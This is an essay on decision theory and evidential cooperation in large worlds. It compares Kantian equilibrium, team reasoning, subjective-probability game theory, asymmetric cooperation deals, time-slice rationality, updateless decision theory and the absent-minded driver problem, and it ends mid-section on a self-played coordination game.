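In the economist John Roemer's Kantian equilibrium, each player asks what would happen if everyone changed their action in the same way, rather than if she alone changed. In a symmetric game, each player looks for the act she would most like everyone to take, which leads to Hofstadter's answer. Roemer also covers players in different positions. In one version, a set of contributions is an equilibrium if nobody would prefer all contributions to be scaled up or down by the same factor.

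Suppose that a unit of Ann's help is worth 8 to Bob, a unit of his is worth 1 to her, and giving *x* units costs the giver *x*²/2. In a Nash equilibrium, neither gives anything. If Ann gives 2 and Bob gives 4, she gets 4 − 2 = 2 and he gets 16 − 8 = 8. If both multiplied what they give by *r*, Ann would get 4*r* − 2*r*² and Bob 16*r* − 8*r*². Both expressions are highest when *r* is 1, so neither wants everyone to give more or less. The result is also Pareto optimal, and Roemer has proved that this holds for a broad class of games. (Giving nothing also passes the test, because multiplying zero changes nothing.)

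Roemer also considers another version of the test, which asks whether anyone would like everybody to add the same amount to their contribution. In the example, this version requires Ann to give 1 and Bob to give 8. She gets 7.5, and he loses 24. Both versions rule out waste, but they divide the gains very differently. So the players must be willing to reason this way and must also agree on what counts as "the same change". Roemer bases that willingness on solidarity and trust, and doesn't claim that a player's own change would make others change. His theory fits people who think they face a common problem better than it fits strangers who can't tell whether anyone else thinks so.

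In the theory of team reasoning developed by Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold, Ann asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" She finds the combination of acts that best serves the group's aim and does her part. In the original High–Low game, the best combination is for both players to press High. Ordinary best-response reasoning doesn't establish that they should, even if they care only about the group, because pressing Low is still best for someone who expects the other to press Low. This is good evidence that team reasoning is more than unselfishness.

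Bacharach allowed for doubt about who else is reasoning as part of the team. Suppose each player reasons this way with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise presses Low. If the team's plan is High, each player's expected payoff is 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)². If the plan is Low, each gets 1 for certain, so High is the better plan when *w* exceeds 2/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, what team reasoning recommends depends on the group's aim. If the aim is to maximize the average payoff, and those outside the team defect, a plan to cooperate yields 1 + *w* and a plan to defect yields 1. A team reasoner therefore cooperates even if she thinks Bob will almost certainly defect, since he gains more than she loses. But ECL is supposed to give a reason to cooperate to someone who cares only about her own values, and team reasoning doesn't give her one. Bacharach thought that identifying with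 a group was a psychological matter that depends on how people see their situation, and Sugden adds that members need assurance that the others reason in the same way. Agents in unconnected parts of the universe have little to make them feel like a team, and they would still have to agree on what the team wants.

### Is independence just another assumption?

The obvious objection is that these theories assume the agreement they are supposed to explain. If Bob will do whatever Ann does, cooperation follows easily, but nobody has shown that he will. Fourny replies that Nash also makes an assumption, that Bob would have acted the same way whatever Ann had done. Fourny (2014) calls the rival view, on which others anticipate a player's decision, "no less meaningful". The payoffs don't settle which view is right. The lack of contact doesn't settle it either, because one event can depend on another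 without being caused by it, and Fourny gives measurements on entangled particles as an example. Fourny (2019) treats simultaneous games as decisions so far apart in space and time that no signal could travel between them, so he intends his theory to cover players who cannot interact.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Nash test is neutral, but it doesn't show that the two assumptions are equally modest. In a game where one act dominates, a player who treats the others' choices as fixed can decide without knowing anything about them. Fourny's players, by contrast, have to foresee one another's acts in every possible situation. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) spells out these requirements in a formal model of knowledge. The players must also delete outcomes in the same rounds, because a different order can change the result. The order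 makes no difference in Halpern and Pass's procedure.

In further defence, Fourny borrows Dupuy's argument that the players don't have to predict each other perfectly, as long as they believe that they do. He suggests that this is simpler than the usual assumptions, since nobody has to keep track of who knows what about whom. But everyone has to hold the belief. If Ann holds it and Bob doesn't, she cooperates and he defects, as most of Hofstadter's friends did, so she gets 0.

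An evidentialist can appeal to shared reasoning without claiming that everyone shares it. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability *w* that Bob reasons as she does and will therefore match her, and that otherwise he will defect. Then *p* is *w* and *q* is 0, so she should cooperate if *w* is above 1/2. In Hofstadter's game, suppose that any of the nineteen other players who don't reason like Ann are sure to defect. She should then cooperate only if at least seven do reason like her, since with seven she would earn $21 by cooperating and $19 by defecting. Ann has to estimate how many others share her reasoning, but they don't need to have the same estimate.

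## Can agents cooperate without any equilibrium between them?

An agent who acts on her own estimate of how others will choose doesn't need their estimates to match hers. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, proposed treating every game this way. If Ann is uncertain what Bob will do, she should use whatever she knows about him to give probabilities to his possible acts, then choose her own act with the highest expected utility. Bob should do the same for her acts. Kadane and Larkey saw no reason why the two sets of probabilities should fit together, so they didn't see the point of looking for solutions to a game that ignore what its players believe about each other.

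Harsanyi replied that Kadane and Larkey's approach ignores information. If Ann knows that Bob is rational and expects her to be rational too, she can't reasonably assign just any probabilities to his acts. Harsanyi held that game theory's main task is to work out which probabilities this knowledge supports, and Kadane and Larkey don't do this.

Kadane and Larkey's view allows Ann to treat Bob's rationality as one more piece of evidence about what he will do. They disagree with Harsanyi about how much that evidence should narrow her beliefs. Bernheim's work on rationalizable strategies, published two years later, suggests that in many games it narrows them little, since even common knowledge of rationality leaves a wide range of beliefs open. But if Ann knows that Bob is a competent causal decision theorist, she would be foolish to think he might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Harsanyi's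 objection is therefore strongest when players know a good deal about how the others reason. It is weaker for agents in separate parts of a large universe, who know very little about each other's reasoning.

Applying this approach to evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) only requires letting Ann's probabilities for Bob's acts depend on what she does.

### Oesterheld's argument as one agent's calculation

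In Oesterheld's argument for ECL, Ann estimates how much more likely each agent she can't reach is to cooperate if she does. She multiplies that by how much its cooperation would benefit her, adds up the results and compares the total with what she gives up by cooperating. In his example of a billion agents, she expects ten million more of them to cooperate if she does, and nobody else has to share that expectation.

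Ann also doesn't need to know which agents they are. Oesterheld compares her to someone drawing from a box of a million balls, where each draw independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. That person doesn't know which balls are blue but can be confident the box contains quite a few. Similarly, Ann can think her choice is probably unconnected with any particular stranger's and still be nearly certain that it is connected with many strangers' choices.

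The comparison assumes that the chances are independent. If they were all-or-nothing instead, Ann would be connected either with a vast number of agents or, far more likely, with none. Her expected number of extra cooperators could be the same, but she would most likely get none.

Agents whose choices are independent of Ann's do not affect whether she should cooperate. Treutlein shows this by dividing the players into cooperators, whose acts may depend on one another, and everyone else, whose acts are independent of the cooperators' acts. Ann receives the same from the second group whatever she does. He adds that this independence assumption may not be entirely realistic, because Ann might think that some agents in the second group are less likely to cooperate if she does. For those agents, *q* would be higher than *p*, which would count against cooperating.

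Treutlein's full model requires much more than this, because it assumes that the players have a common prior and common knowledge of the situation. He concedes that both assumptions are unrealistic for ECL, at least among humans, and he is unsure how far ECL breaks down without them. Ann's own calculation still works without them. She has no guarantee that the others will reach the same conclusion, but her *p* and *q* should already reflect any doubt she has about that.

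### When two agents estimate the connection differently

Ann and Bob's estimates don't have to differ by much for their choices to come apart. Suppose that they play the standard prisoner's dilemma, that both follow evidential decision theory (EDT), and that each has these estimates of the other:

| | *p* | *q* | *p* − *q* | Cooperating is worth (2*p*) | Defecting is worth (1 + 2*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
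| **Ann** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| **Bob** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The gap has to exceed 1/2, so Ann cooperates and gets 0, while Bob defects and gets 3.

This looks like a serious drawback of doing without equilibrium. Two people followed the same theory perfectly, and one got the worst possible result. If both had used Ann's estimates, they would have got 2 each. Two causal decision theorists would have got 1 each, whatever their estimates.

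But an equilibrium concept would not have helped Ann. An observer could have used it to see that the two players' beliefs were inconsistent with each other, but it would not have shown either player whose beliefs to change. Suppose Ann had somehow learned Bob's estimates, and that he follows EDT. She could then have worked out that he would defect whatever she did. Her *p* and *q* would both have fallen to zero, and she would have defected too. With this knowledge, the players would have reached an equilibrium of mutual defection.

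Causal reasoners also fail in this way sometimes. In the High–Low game, Ann and Bob each chose the best response to their own beliefs and both got nothing. Under any theory on which people should act on their beliefs, people whose beliefs differ will sometimes choose acts that fit together badly. When Ann cooperated, she had also allowed for Bob defecting, since a *p* of 0.8 leaves a one in five chance of it. She took a reasonable risk and lost, so the outcome is mostly due to her situation, and choosing a different solution concept would not change that.

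Ann and Bob's disagreement did harm only because their estimates, 0.4 and 0.6, were on opposite sides of the threshold of 1/2. In the game that Oesterheld adapted from Hofstadter, with a million other players, EDT recommends cooperating whenever the gap exceeds 0.0000025. Ann and Bob would both cooperate in that game, even with the same disagreement. If ECL is like that game, agents can disagree widely about how strongly their choices are connected and still help one another.

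A more serious problem is that if each agent only has to act on her own estimates, the theory gives no grounds for criticising an agent who never helps anyone, provided she thinks her choice is no evidence about anyone else's. The case for ECL then depends on whether there are good reasons to prefer one estimate over another.

### Where do *p* and *q* come from?

Treutlein argues that Ann can't cleanly separate estimating what a similar but not identical agent would do from deciding whether to cooperate, as she could estimate the chance of rain before deciding whether to take an umbrella. To judge what the agent would do if she cooperated, she has to work out how it would reason, and it may be working out how she would reason. She has to make some choices while forming the estimate, and those choices can affect what she ends up believing. Harsanyi had a related worry about treating another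 reasoner as one more uncertain fact. Treutlein still thinks that people should form such beliefs as well as they can. But Max Daniel, who commented on a draft of Treutlein's paper, connected the problem with his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans, and thought that writers on ECL had paid it too little attention.

There may also be no correct estimate for Ann to find. Suppose she and Bob are computer programs, and each can read the other's code but can't run it to the end. Ann notices that the programs have a similar structure, or that the same training process produced both, and becomes more confident that they will give the same output. But it is hard to say what would make a particular degree of confidence correct.

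Many questions about what would have happened have answers, at least in principle. To work out what the world would be like if a law of physics were different, one can put the new law into the equations and calculate. This method fails for the question of whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of pi were 9, because assuming the wrong digit leads to a contradiction. Ann's question about Bob has the same problem. Given its inputs, her program has exactly one possible output. If that output is "cooperate", then asking what Bob's program would do if hers gave "defect" assumes something mathematically impossible. She can take the question seriously only because she doesn't yet know her own output.

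Experience can't fully settle her estimates either. Mathematicians learn which of their hunches to trust by seeing which conjectures turn out to be true, but Ann can test her estimate of *q*, the probability that Bob cooperates if she defects, only by defecting. If she cooperates, she never tests it, even though her decision depended on *q* as much as on *p*. So two reasoners could agree about every mathematical fact that either of them will ever check and still have different values for *p* − *q*. The strength of the connection is then subjective in a strong sense, because they can't find out who was right, as people who disagree because they have different evidence usually can.

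Suppose Ann is considering a commitment that would make it easier for her and Bob to cooperate. Her method of analysing Bob's code suggests that he would respond badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob's method of analysing the same code suggests that he would have responded well, so he is surprised when she doesn't. They lose the benefits of cooperating, and neither learns anything that would prevent this from happening again.

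Agents who see each other's choices could reduce this problem by occasionally acting at random. If Ann sometimes cooperated when she didn't think it was worthwhile, she might discover that Bob reciprocated. Such experiments are risky, because a random defection might ruin an arrangement that was working. In ECL, though, Ann would learn nothing about distant agents this way, because she never finds out what they did. Neither *p* nor *q* is ever tested. She can try out her methods only on the people and programs around her.

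Some estimates are still better than others. If Bob is an exact copy of Ann with the same inputs, she can prove that his output is the same as hers. The less he resembles her, the more freedom she has in choosing an estimate, and most of the agents that matter for ECL resemble her only slightly. Perhaps all highly capable reasoners end up reasoning about such cases in the same way, because the methods that work best on real mathematics also agree about impossible cases, but nobody has shown this.

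If the connection is subjective, Kadane and Larkey's position is easier to defend, because there is no correct value that everyone's beliefs ought to match. But persuading anyone to take part in ECL becomes harder, because an agent who thinks the gap is large and an agent who thinks it is zero may both be reasoning well, and neither has grounds for telling the other to change her mind.

### Do agents mostly resemble those who share their values?

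Jim Buhler assumes the opposite, that whether two agents' decisions are connected is an objective fact. In a 2023 essay, which he warns may not reflect his current views, he accepts that ECL is rational in theory but denies that it should change what humans do.

Buhler imagines someone who wants to devote her career to reducing suffering and then learns about ECL. ECL gives her a reason to change her plans only if some of the agents whose decisions are connected with hers have different values, and only if she can find out roughly what those values are and how common each is. He thinks it very unlikely that she can find this out.

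He begins by arguing that two agents' decisions are connected only if the agents have compatible decision theories, process information in similar ways, and have received similar enough evidence to reach the same view about whether they are connected. Human reasoning is too unstable for this to happen easily. The same argument may persuade someone one day and not another, depending on her mood or who presents it, so even two versions of the same person might not be connected.

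The agents most likely to pass such a demanding test are those with a similar history. Buhler compares them to animals that look and behave alike, which usually have a recent common ancestor and much more rarely evolved their similar traits separately. But agents with a similar history tend to have similar values, which leaves them little to trade. A few connected agents may have different values, but they will have come to resemble her by unusual routes, so she can't assume that they want what cooperators in general want. Buhler thinks that if she guesses what they want, she is more likely to waste her effort than to gain anything.

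*Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025), which dates back to 2023, reaches a similar conclusion, and Buhler considers it the better version of the argument. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies his doubts to humans and early AI systems, and thinks the same doubts probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

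Oesterheld anticipated part of this criticism. He asks how we can cooperate with agents whose values we know so little about, and concludes that we have at least some clues. Buhler accepts that there may be clues about the values of cooperators in general, but denies that we can learn much from them about the particular cooperators whose decisions are connected with ours.

For simplicity, Buhler treats two agents' decisions as either connected or not. If connections come in degrees, the instability of human reasoning weakens all of Ann's connections, including those with agents who share her values. Whether she still has a reason to cooperate depends on how much weaker her connections are with agents who don't share her values.

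### How much connection across values is enough?

Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* works out when two parties in very different positions can both expect to gain from cooperating. In one example, Bob receives $5 if Ann gives up $1, and he can send her as much money as he likes. Each must act without seeing what the other does. Each thinks that keeping to a deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep to it. Finnveden suggests that Bob should send $2.33. Ann then expects to gain half of $2.33, minus the $1 she pays, which is about $0.17. Bob expects to gain half of $5, minus the $2.33 he sends, which is also about $0.17.

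There is a general rule for when such a deal exists. Let *c*<sub>A</sub> be Ann's estimate of how much her keeping to the deal raises the probability that Bob keeps to it, and *c*<sub>B</sub> Bob's estimate of how much his doing so raises the probability that she does. Let *L*<sub>A</sub> be how much Bob gains for each unit that Ann gives up, and *L*<sub>B</sub> how much Ann gains for each unit that Bob gives up. If she gives up *a* and he gives up *b*, then:

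- Ann expects to gain if *c*<sub>A</sub> × *L*<sub>B</sub> × *b* is greater than *a*
- Bob expects to gain if *c*<sub>B</sub> × *L*<sub>A</sub> × *a* is greater than *b*

They can choose amounts that satisfy both conditions whenever *c*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>B</sub> × *L*<sub>A</sub> × *L*<sub>B</sub> is greater than 1. In the example, this product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25, and any transfer between $2 and $2.50 works.

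The rule doesn't require Ann and Bob to agree about how strongly their choices are connected. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2. With Ann's gap of 0.6 and Bob's of 0.4, the product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2 × 2 = 0.96, which is below 1, so there would be no deal even if they could adjust how much they helped. If Ann's gap were 0.7, the product would be 1.12, and both could expect to gain if Ann cooperated fully and Bob gave between about 71% and 80% as much help. So some disagreements that prevent cooperation when each player must cooperate fully or not at all would not prevent it if they could cooperate partially.

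They would still have to find the right amount without talking. Finnveden says his calculation assumes common knowledge of all these quantities. That assumption is awkward for an evidentialist, because once she can deduce what Bob will do, her choice is no longer evidence about his. So each would have to know the other's estimates but remain uncertain whether the other would act on them.

The rule changes in a large universe. Finnveden imagines agents who want as many paperclips as possible and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Agents elsewhere want staples and pay $6 to make either. For the price of one paperclip, a paperclip-lover can make six staples, while a staple-lover gives up one staple for each paperclip. Suppose that if one agent keeps to a deal, an agent of the other kind is 10 percentage points more likely to keep to it. With one agent of each kind, the product is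 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low for a deal.

Suppose there are vast numbers of both kinds, and that each agent's choice raises the probability that others of its own kind make the same choice by 20 percentage points. What a paperclip-lover makes in her own region barely affects the total. If she cooperates, she loses paperclips mainly because other paperclip-lovers become more likely to make fewer of them. So one has to divide her influence over the other kind by her influence over her own kind, and do the same for the staple-lovers. The product becomes (0.1/0.2) × (0.1/0.2) × 6 × 1 = 1.5, so a deal exists.

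This answers part of Buhler's argument, because if human reasoning is so unstable that all of these influences are a thousand times smaller, their ratios stay the same and the deal is still worthwhile. It also weakens a possible defence of ECL. Buhler concedes in a note that a huge number of connected agents might make the gains large even if very few of them had different values. But in Finnveden's formula, the number of agents on each side cancels out, because a deal can be lopsided enough to make up for any difference in numbers. Having more agents therefore increases the total gain from an existing deal but doesn't make a new deal possible.

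The shared-values objection is therefore about the ratios. If each kind has a tenth as much influence over the other kind as over its own, *L*<sub>A</sub> × *L*<sub>B</sub> has to exceed 100, as it would if each could do more than ten times as much for the other as it gave up. Finnveden expects the product of the two ratios to be below 1 in any reasonable situation, since agents usually have more influence over those more like them, but he hasn't proved it.

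With diminishing returns, an agent loses very little value by giving the first bit of help, so some deal nearly always exists, though it may be too small to matter. Treutlein considers two kinds of agents with equal resources, where the value of spending resources on a goal grows with the square root of the amount spent. Let *f* be the fraction of the other agents that have the other kind's values. If everyone divides their resources between the two goals in the best way, each agent's expected value rises by a factor of √(1 + (*f*/(1 − *f*))²), compared with everyone pursuing only their own goal. The gain is 41% when *f* is 1/2, about 5% when it is 1/4 and 0.6% when it is 1/10. With logarithmic returns, the gains shrink more slowly as *f* falls.

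Treutlein argues that if Ann doubts whether agents with other values cooperate, the effect is the same as if there were fewer such agents. If the two kinds are equally common but she is nine times as likely to be connected with an agent of her own kind as with one of the other, *f* is in effect 1/10. A moderately strong tendency for agents to be connected with their own kind would therefore leave Ann with little reason to change her plans, unless she could help others while giving up unusually little. So Buhler and DiGiovanni don't have to show that agents with different values are entirely unconnected.

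Ann would also need to know how common each kind is to choose the right amount of help. Finnveden points out that agents may disagree about this without anyone making a mistake, because each can take her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common. Such disagreement could prevent a deal, or occasionally make one possible.

### Can very different agents make the same choice?

In Finnveden's examples, one agent might make staples while another transfers money, yet both count as "keeping to the deal". He justifies this by counting the use of a decision procedure as an action. An agent could look for a joint plan that everyone involved expects to be better than pursuing their own values, and then carry out its part. One can argue for using this procedure without mentioning the agent's values or options, so agents in very different positions might be alike in whether they accept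 the argument.

A simpler proposal asks agents to make just one commitment, which is to do their best from now on to benefit the combined values of everyone with whom they cooperate in this way. It assumes that the idea is natural enough to occur to many agents, that they can bind themselves to it, and that they are in similar positions when deciding whether to commit. An agent who makes staples and one who relieves suffering would then face the same choice, even though they would carry out the commitment differently. This is also a direct reply to Buhler and DiGiovanni, because Ann would be connected with everyone who found the argument for committing persuasive, and its persuasiveness needn't depend much on what they value.

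Such a commitment could be useful even to someone who knows little about the other agents. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, argues that an agent is better off if it influences many others to adopt a cooperative policy and enough of them would otherwise have done something worse by its values. It suggests making future AI systems cooperative towards other value systems, because this would probably benefit many of the agents involved even if we can't tell who they are or what they want.

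The weak point is the assumption that agents can bind themselves. Suppose Ann sincerely resolves to help a broad range of values. A year later, she has to choose between an act that would help many strangers and one that would help her own cause. Her resolution doesn't bind her, so she has to decide again, and the agents whose decisions are connected with hers are now those who reason as she does in that situation. They are likely to be a much narrower group than those who considered the original commitment, so the shared-values objection applies again.

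She could try to change herself now so that she will want to keep the resolution later, perhaps by spending more time with people who have different values. But the more specific her method is, the fewer agents face the same choice about whether to use it. It would also be risky to let an argument with so many disputed steps persuade her to change her values permanently. An ideal agent might make a commitment that it could undo if the argument turned out to be mistaken, but people can't reprogram themselves like that.

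This reply is strong for humans but weaker for agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures. Treutlein assumes that agents can commit to a compromise, which he considers plausible if they really have that ability or never learn enough to change their minds. Even then, their positions may not be very similar. An agent that wants something almost anyone could easily provide can expect to gain more from a general commitment than one that wants something rare and difficult. Each may know which kind it is before it decides, in which case its values could affect whether it commits.

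## Should the agent choose an act or a policy?

When Ann reconsiders a resolution she made a year ago, she might ask which act is best now, treating the resolution as just a fact about her past. Or she might ask which policy is best and then do what it prescribes for her actual situation. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation she might turn out to be in. She can use evidential decision theory (EDT) to answer either question, but the answers may conflict.

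### A gift decided by a coin

Suppose Ann and Bob live in separate regions of the universe, and each can do something that the other values. A fair coin toss chooses one of them, who can then give up 1 unit of utility to give the other 3. Only the chosen agent has a decision to make, and both know how the coin landed before that agent acts.

Before the toss, Ann can compare a policy of giving if the coin picks her with a policy of refusing. Let *p* now be the probability that Bob's policy is to give if hers is to give, and *q* the probability that his is to give if hers is to refuse. Then:

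- a policy of giving is worth ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3*p*
- a policy of refusing is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 3*q*

Giving is better when *p* − *q* exceeds 1/3. If Bob is an exact copy of Ann, giving is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0.

Now suppose the coin picks Ann. Bob can't give her anything, whatever his policy was, so what her choice shows about him no longer matters. She loses 1 by giving and gains nothing, so under EDT she should refuse, even if Bob is her exact copy. Bob would likewise refuse if the coin had picked him. Two copies who use EDT to decide after the toss therefore get 0 each, although a policy of giving would have had an expected payoff of 1 for each of them.

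A causal decision theorist would refuse at either stage, because her policy has no effect on Bob's. So Ann needs evidence about Bob in order to give, but she must also decide from a standpoint at which that evidence still matters.

### Do earlier plans bind later selves?

The philosopher Brian Hedden holds that Ann is not bound by a plan merely because she made it. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), he argues that when we judge whether someone is rational, her relation to her earlier and later selves is not importantly different from her relation to other people. On his view, norms of rationality apply to a time-slice, which is a person at one moment, and what she ought to believe or do depends only on her mental state at that moment. Sarah Moss has defended a similar view.

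Hedden is motivated partly by puzzles about personal identity, in which it is unclear whether two time-slices belong to the same person. It would be odd if Ann had to solve such a puzzle before she could know what to do. He also thinks that rationality depends only on what is in a person's mind now, which could be the same even if her past had been different.

In his earlier thesis, *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden applies this idea to choice. He argues that a person's options are all and only the decisions she can make at present. Philosophers often call a belief or preference irrational because someone who has it will act over time in a way she can see is bad for her. Hedden rejects such arguments because the harm comes from a sequence of acts, and no time-slice has the whole sequence among its options.

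Critics have replied that rationality also governs what happens between moments. Podgorski's *A Reply to the Synchronist* proposes norms for mental processes, which take time. Hedden's *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* answers that such norms may exist, as long as they derive from norms about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm that spans time, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. But requiring Ann to fill in the details of her plans doesn't obviously forbid her to abandon one that has become costly, so these objections may not give her a reason to pay.

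On the view in DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency*, Ann before the toss and Ann after it are separate decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. The earlier Ann should bind the later one to give if she really can and *p* − *q* for doing so exceeds 1/3. Time-slice rationality already supports this, since binding herself is something she can do now. But an intention to give doesn't bind the later Ann. DiGiovanni compares it to endorsing a social norm, which doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

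### Acting on the policy one would have chosen

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory implies that Ann should do the opposite. She should choose using the probabilities she had before she learned which situation she was in. If giving was the best policy before the toss, she should give after it, even though she knows she will lose 1 and gain nothing.

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Abram Demski describes two of the main versions of the theory. In the original version, the agent makes an observation and then asks what would happen if its program responded to it with one act or another. In the revised version, the agent finds the best complete policy and then looks up what that policy prescribes for its observation.

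Vladimir Slepnev illustrates the difference in the discussion under his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. An experimenter puts two people in separate rooms and tells each to press one of two buttons, which may or may not be the same for both. They get $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Suppose the experimenter tells Ann to press button 1. If she considers only how agents with that instruction respond, she can't prove that obeying leads to $500, because Bob may have a different instruction. If she compares complete policies, she sees that "always obey" is best. A commenter replied that an agent who used probabilities instead of proofs would obey anyway, unless she thought that her obedience made Bob's less likely.

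Functional decision theory, a closely related theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has an agent consider every place where its decision procedure runs. The agent must still settle whether to ignore what it has learned. A reader of DiGiovanni's essay suggests that each time-slice of an agent could apply the theory using its current knowledge. Such an agent would cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma, but would refuse to pay once it knew the coin toss had selected it. Slepnev complains that the published theory went back to evaluating single outputs instead of complete policies.

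The obvious argument for updateless choice is that agents who use it do better on average. Two updateless copies expect 1 each from the coin game, while two who reconsider after the toss expect 0. Before the toss, Ann would even pay for a device that forced her to give later. Carlsmith makes a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker, a case in which a driver will rescue someone from the desert only if he foresees that she will pay him in the city. Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't just pay, if she would have set up a costly scheme in the desert to force herself to do so.

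DiGiovanni answers with a variation in which the hitchhiker's mother, who values her daughter's survival as much as the hitchhiker does, finds her safe in the city, and the driver demands that the mother burn five dollars. The mother has no reason to do it, since her daughter is already safe. The hitchhiker is in the same position once she reaches the city. Paying is the best policy only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't yet know that the hitchhiker is safe, so calling it the best policy doesn't give her a reason to pay now.

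The results don't settle the dispute, because each side evaluates them from a different standpoint. An uncomfortable consequence of the time-slice view is that Ann would pay in advance to stop herself from following it. Samuel Fullhart argues more generally that a theory can be self-defeating in this way and still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. DiGiovanni himself allows that it may be reasonable to convince oneself of updatelessness beforehand.

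But that concession helps only if the agent could have committed herself before learning her situation. Ann could have done so before the coin toss, but she was never uncertain whether she would be a human or a distant alien. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents who set aside such knowledge reason from a standpoint none of them ever had. An updateless theorist can reply that it is still the right standpoint for evaluating policies, but he then can't defend its recommendations as the advice of an earlier self who had something to gain.

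### When many pairs toss coins

In a large universe, Ann may have a reason to give even if she uses everything she knows. Suppose there are many pairs of agents, each with its own coin, and that one agent in each pair has Ann's values and the other has Bob's. Suppose also that the agents value gains wherever they occur, as ECL requires. Ann knows that her coin picked her, but in about half of the other pairs the coin picked the agent with Bob's values, who must now decide whether to give 3 to Ann's values.

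Suppose *n* payers have Ann's values and *n* have Bob's. If all the payers with Ann's values do as she does, her giving comes with a total loss of *n*. If it also raises by *s* the probability that each payer with Bob's values gives, it comes with an expected gain of 3*ns*. She should give when *s* exceeds 1/3, the same threshold as before the toss. If agents with the same values don't always act alike, the threshold depends on how much evidence her choice provides about what each group does, as in Finnveden's deals.

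So an ordinary evidentialist and an updateless one can agree when there are enough pairs. They may disagree again if Ann cares only about her own pair, or if a single fact determines what happens in every pair. Suppose one coin toss decided that agents with Ann's values would be the givers in every pair. Then no agent with Bob's values can do anything for Ann's values, and once she knows this, she has no evidential reason to give.

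Some facts about a large universe could have the same effect. Ann might learn that agents with her values are usually rich and that agents with Bob's values can rarely help anyone. An updateless Ann might still help them because they would have helped her if the positions had been reversed. An ordinary evidentialist would help only if enough agents could actually help in return.

### The driver who cannot remember

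A single person can face something like Ann and Bob's problem if she can't carry information from one moment to the next. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver on a highway with two exits that look the same to him. At each exit, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (worth 1).

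If he can't randomise, his best plan is never to exit, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an intersection while following this plan, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. If he then assumes that he would also have exited at the first intersection, he must be there now, so he should continue, which returns him to his original plan and starts the same reasoning again.

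Randomising gives him a better plan. If he continues with probability *x* at each intersection, his expected payoff is 4*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*², or 4*x* − 3*x*². This is highest when *x* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

One can then ask whether he should keep to this plan on reaching an intersection. He passes the first one on every trip and reaches the second on two thirds of his trips, so if he follows the plan, three in five of his visits are to the first. Suppose he also assumes that he will follow the plan at the other intersection, whatever he does now. Then:

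- exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Neither is better, so he has no reason to change the plan at this intersection alone. The best policy is therefore also an equilibrium among his time-slices. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds in general for a single person with imperfect memory, provided each time-slice treats what the others do as fixed. The value of 8/5 is higher than 4/3 because considering his visits one at a time counts the trips that reach the second intersection twice, and those trips avoid the disastrous area.

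Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) conclude in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They assume that the driver can decide only what to do at his present intersection and can coordinate with himself only before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein find these assumptions plausible but not compulsory. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

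An evidentialist would ask the same question, but letting both choices vary together has a drawback. The table compares four ways the driver might reason. The last column is calculated as of the start of the trip.

| How he reasons | Chance of continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a plan before setting out | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Chooses one act, with his other act fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Chooses a rule for now and later, with his belief about where he is fixed | 4/9 | 1.19 |
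| Chooses a rule and lets his belief about where he is vary with it | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

The 4/9 in the third row is the only probability that the driver wouldn't want to revise on reaching an intersection. The 0.53 comes from a comment under Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which explains that this approach does worse because the driver counts the payoff from a trip past both intersections twice, once for each decision, though he receives it only once.

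So an evidentialist can lose if he both treats his other time-slice's act as connected with his own and counts each trip once for every intersection. Wei Dai recommends that the driver work out the best plan again at each intersection and follow it. This is what updateless decision theory requires, and the driver doesn't need the probability that he is at the first intersection. It also works if he can't randomise, because he then still has a best plan, which is never to exit, even though no plan is an equilibrium among his time-slices. If both time-slices continue, either would prefer to exit, and if both exit, he must be at the first intersection and would prefer to continue.

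### An equilibrium that isn't the best policy

Even when the best policy is an equilibrium among time-slices, there may be worse equilibria too. Suppose Ann plays the High–Low game with herself. She presses either High or Low on Monday and chooses again on Tuesday, when she no longer remembers her first choice. She gets 2 if she presses High both times, 1 if she presses Low both times, and nothing otherwise.

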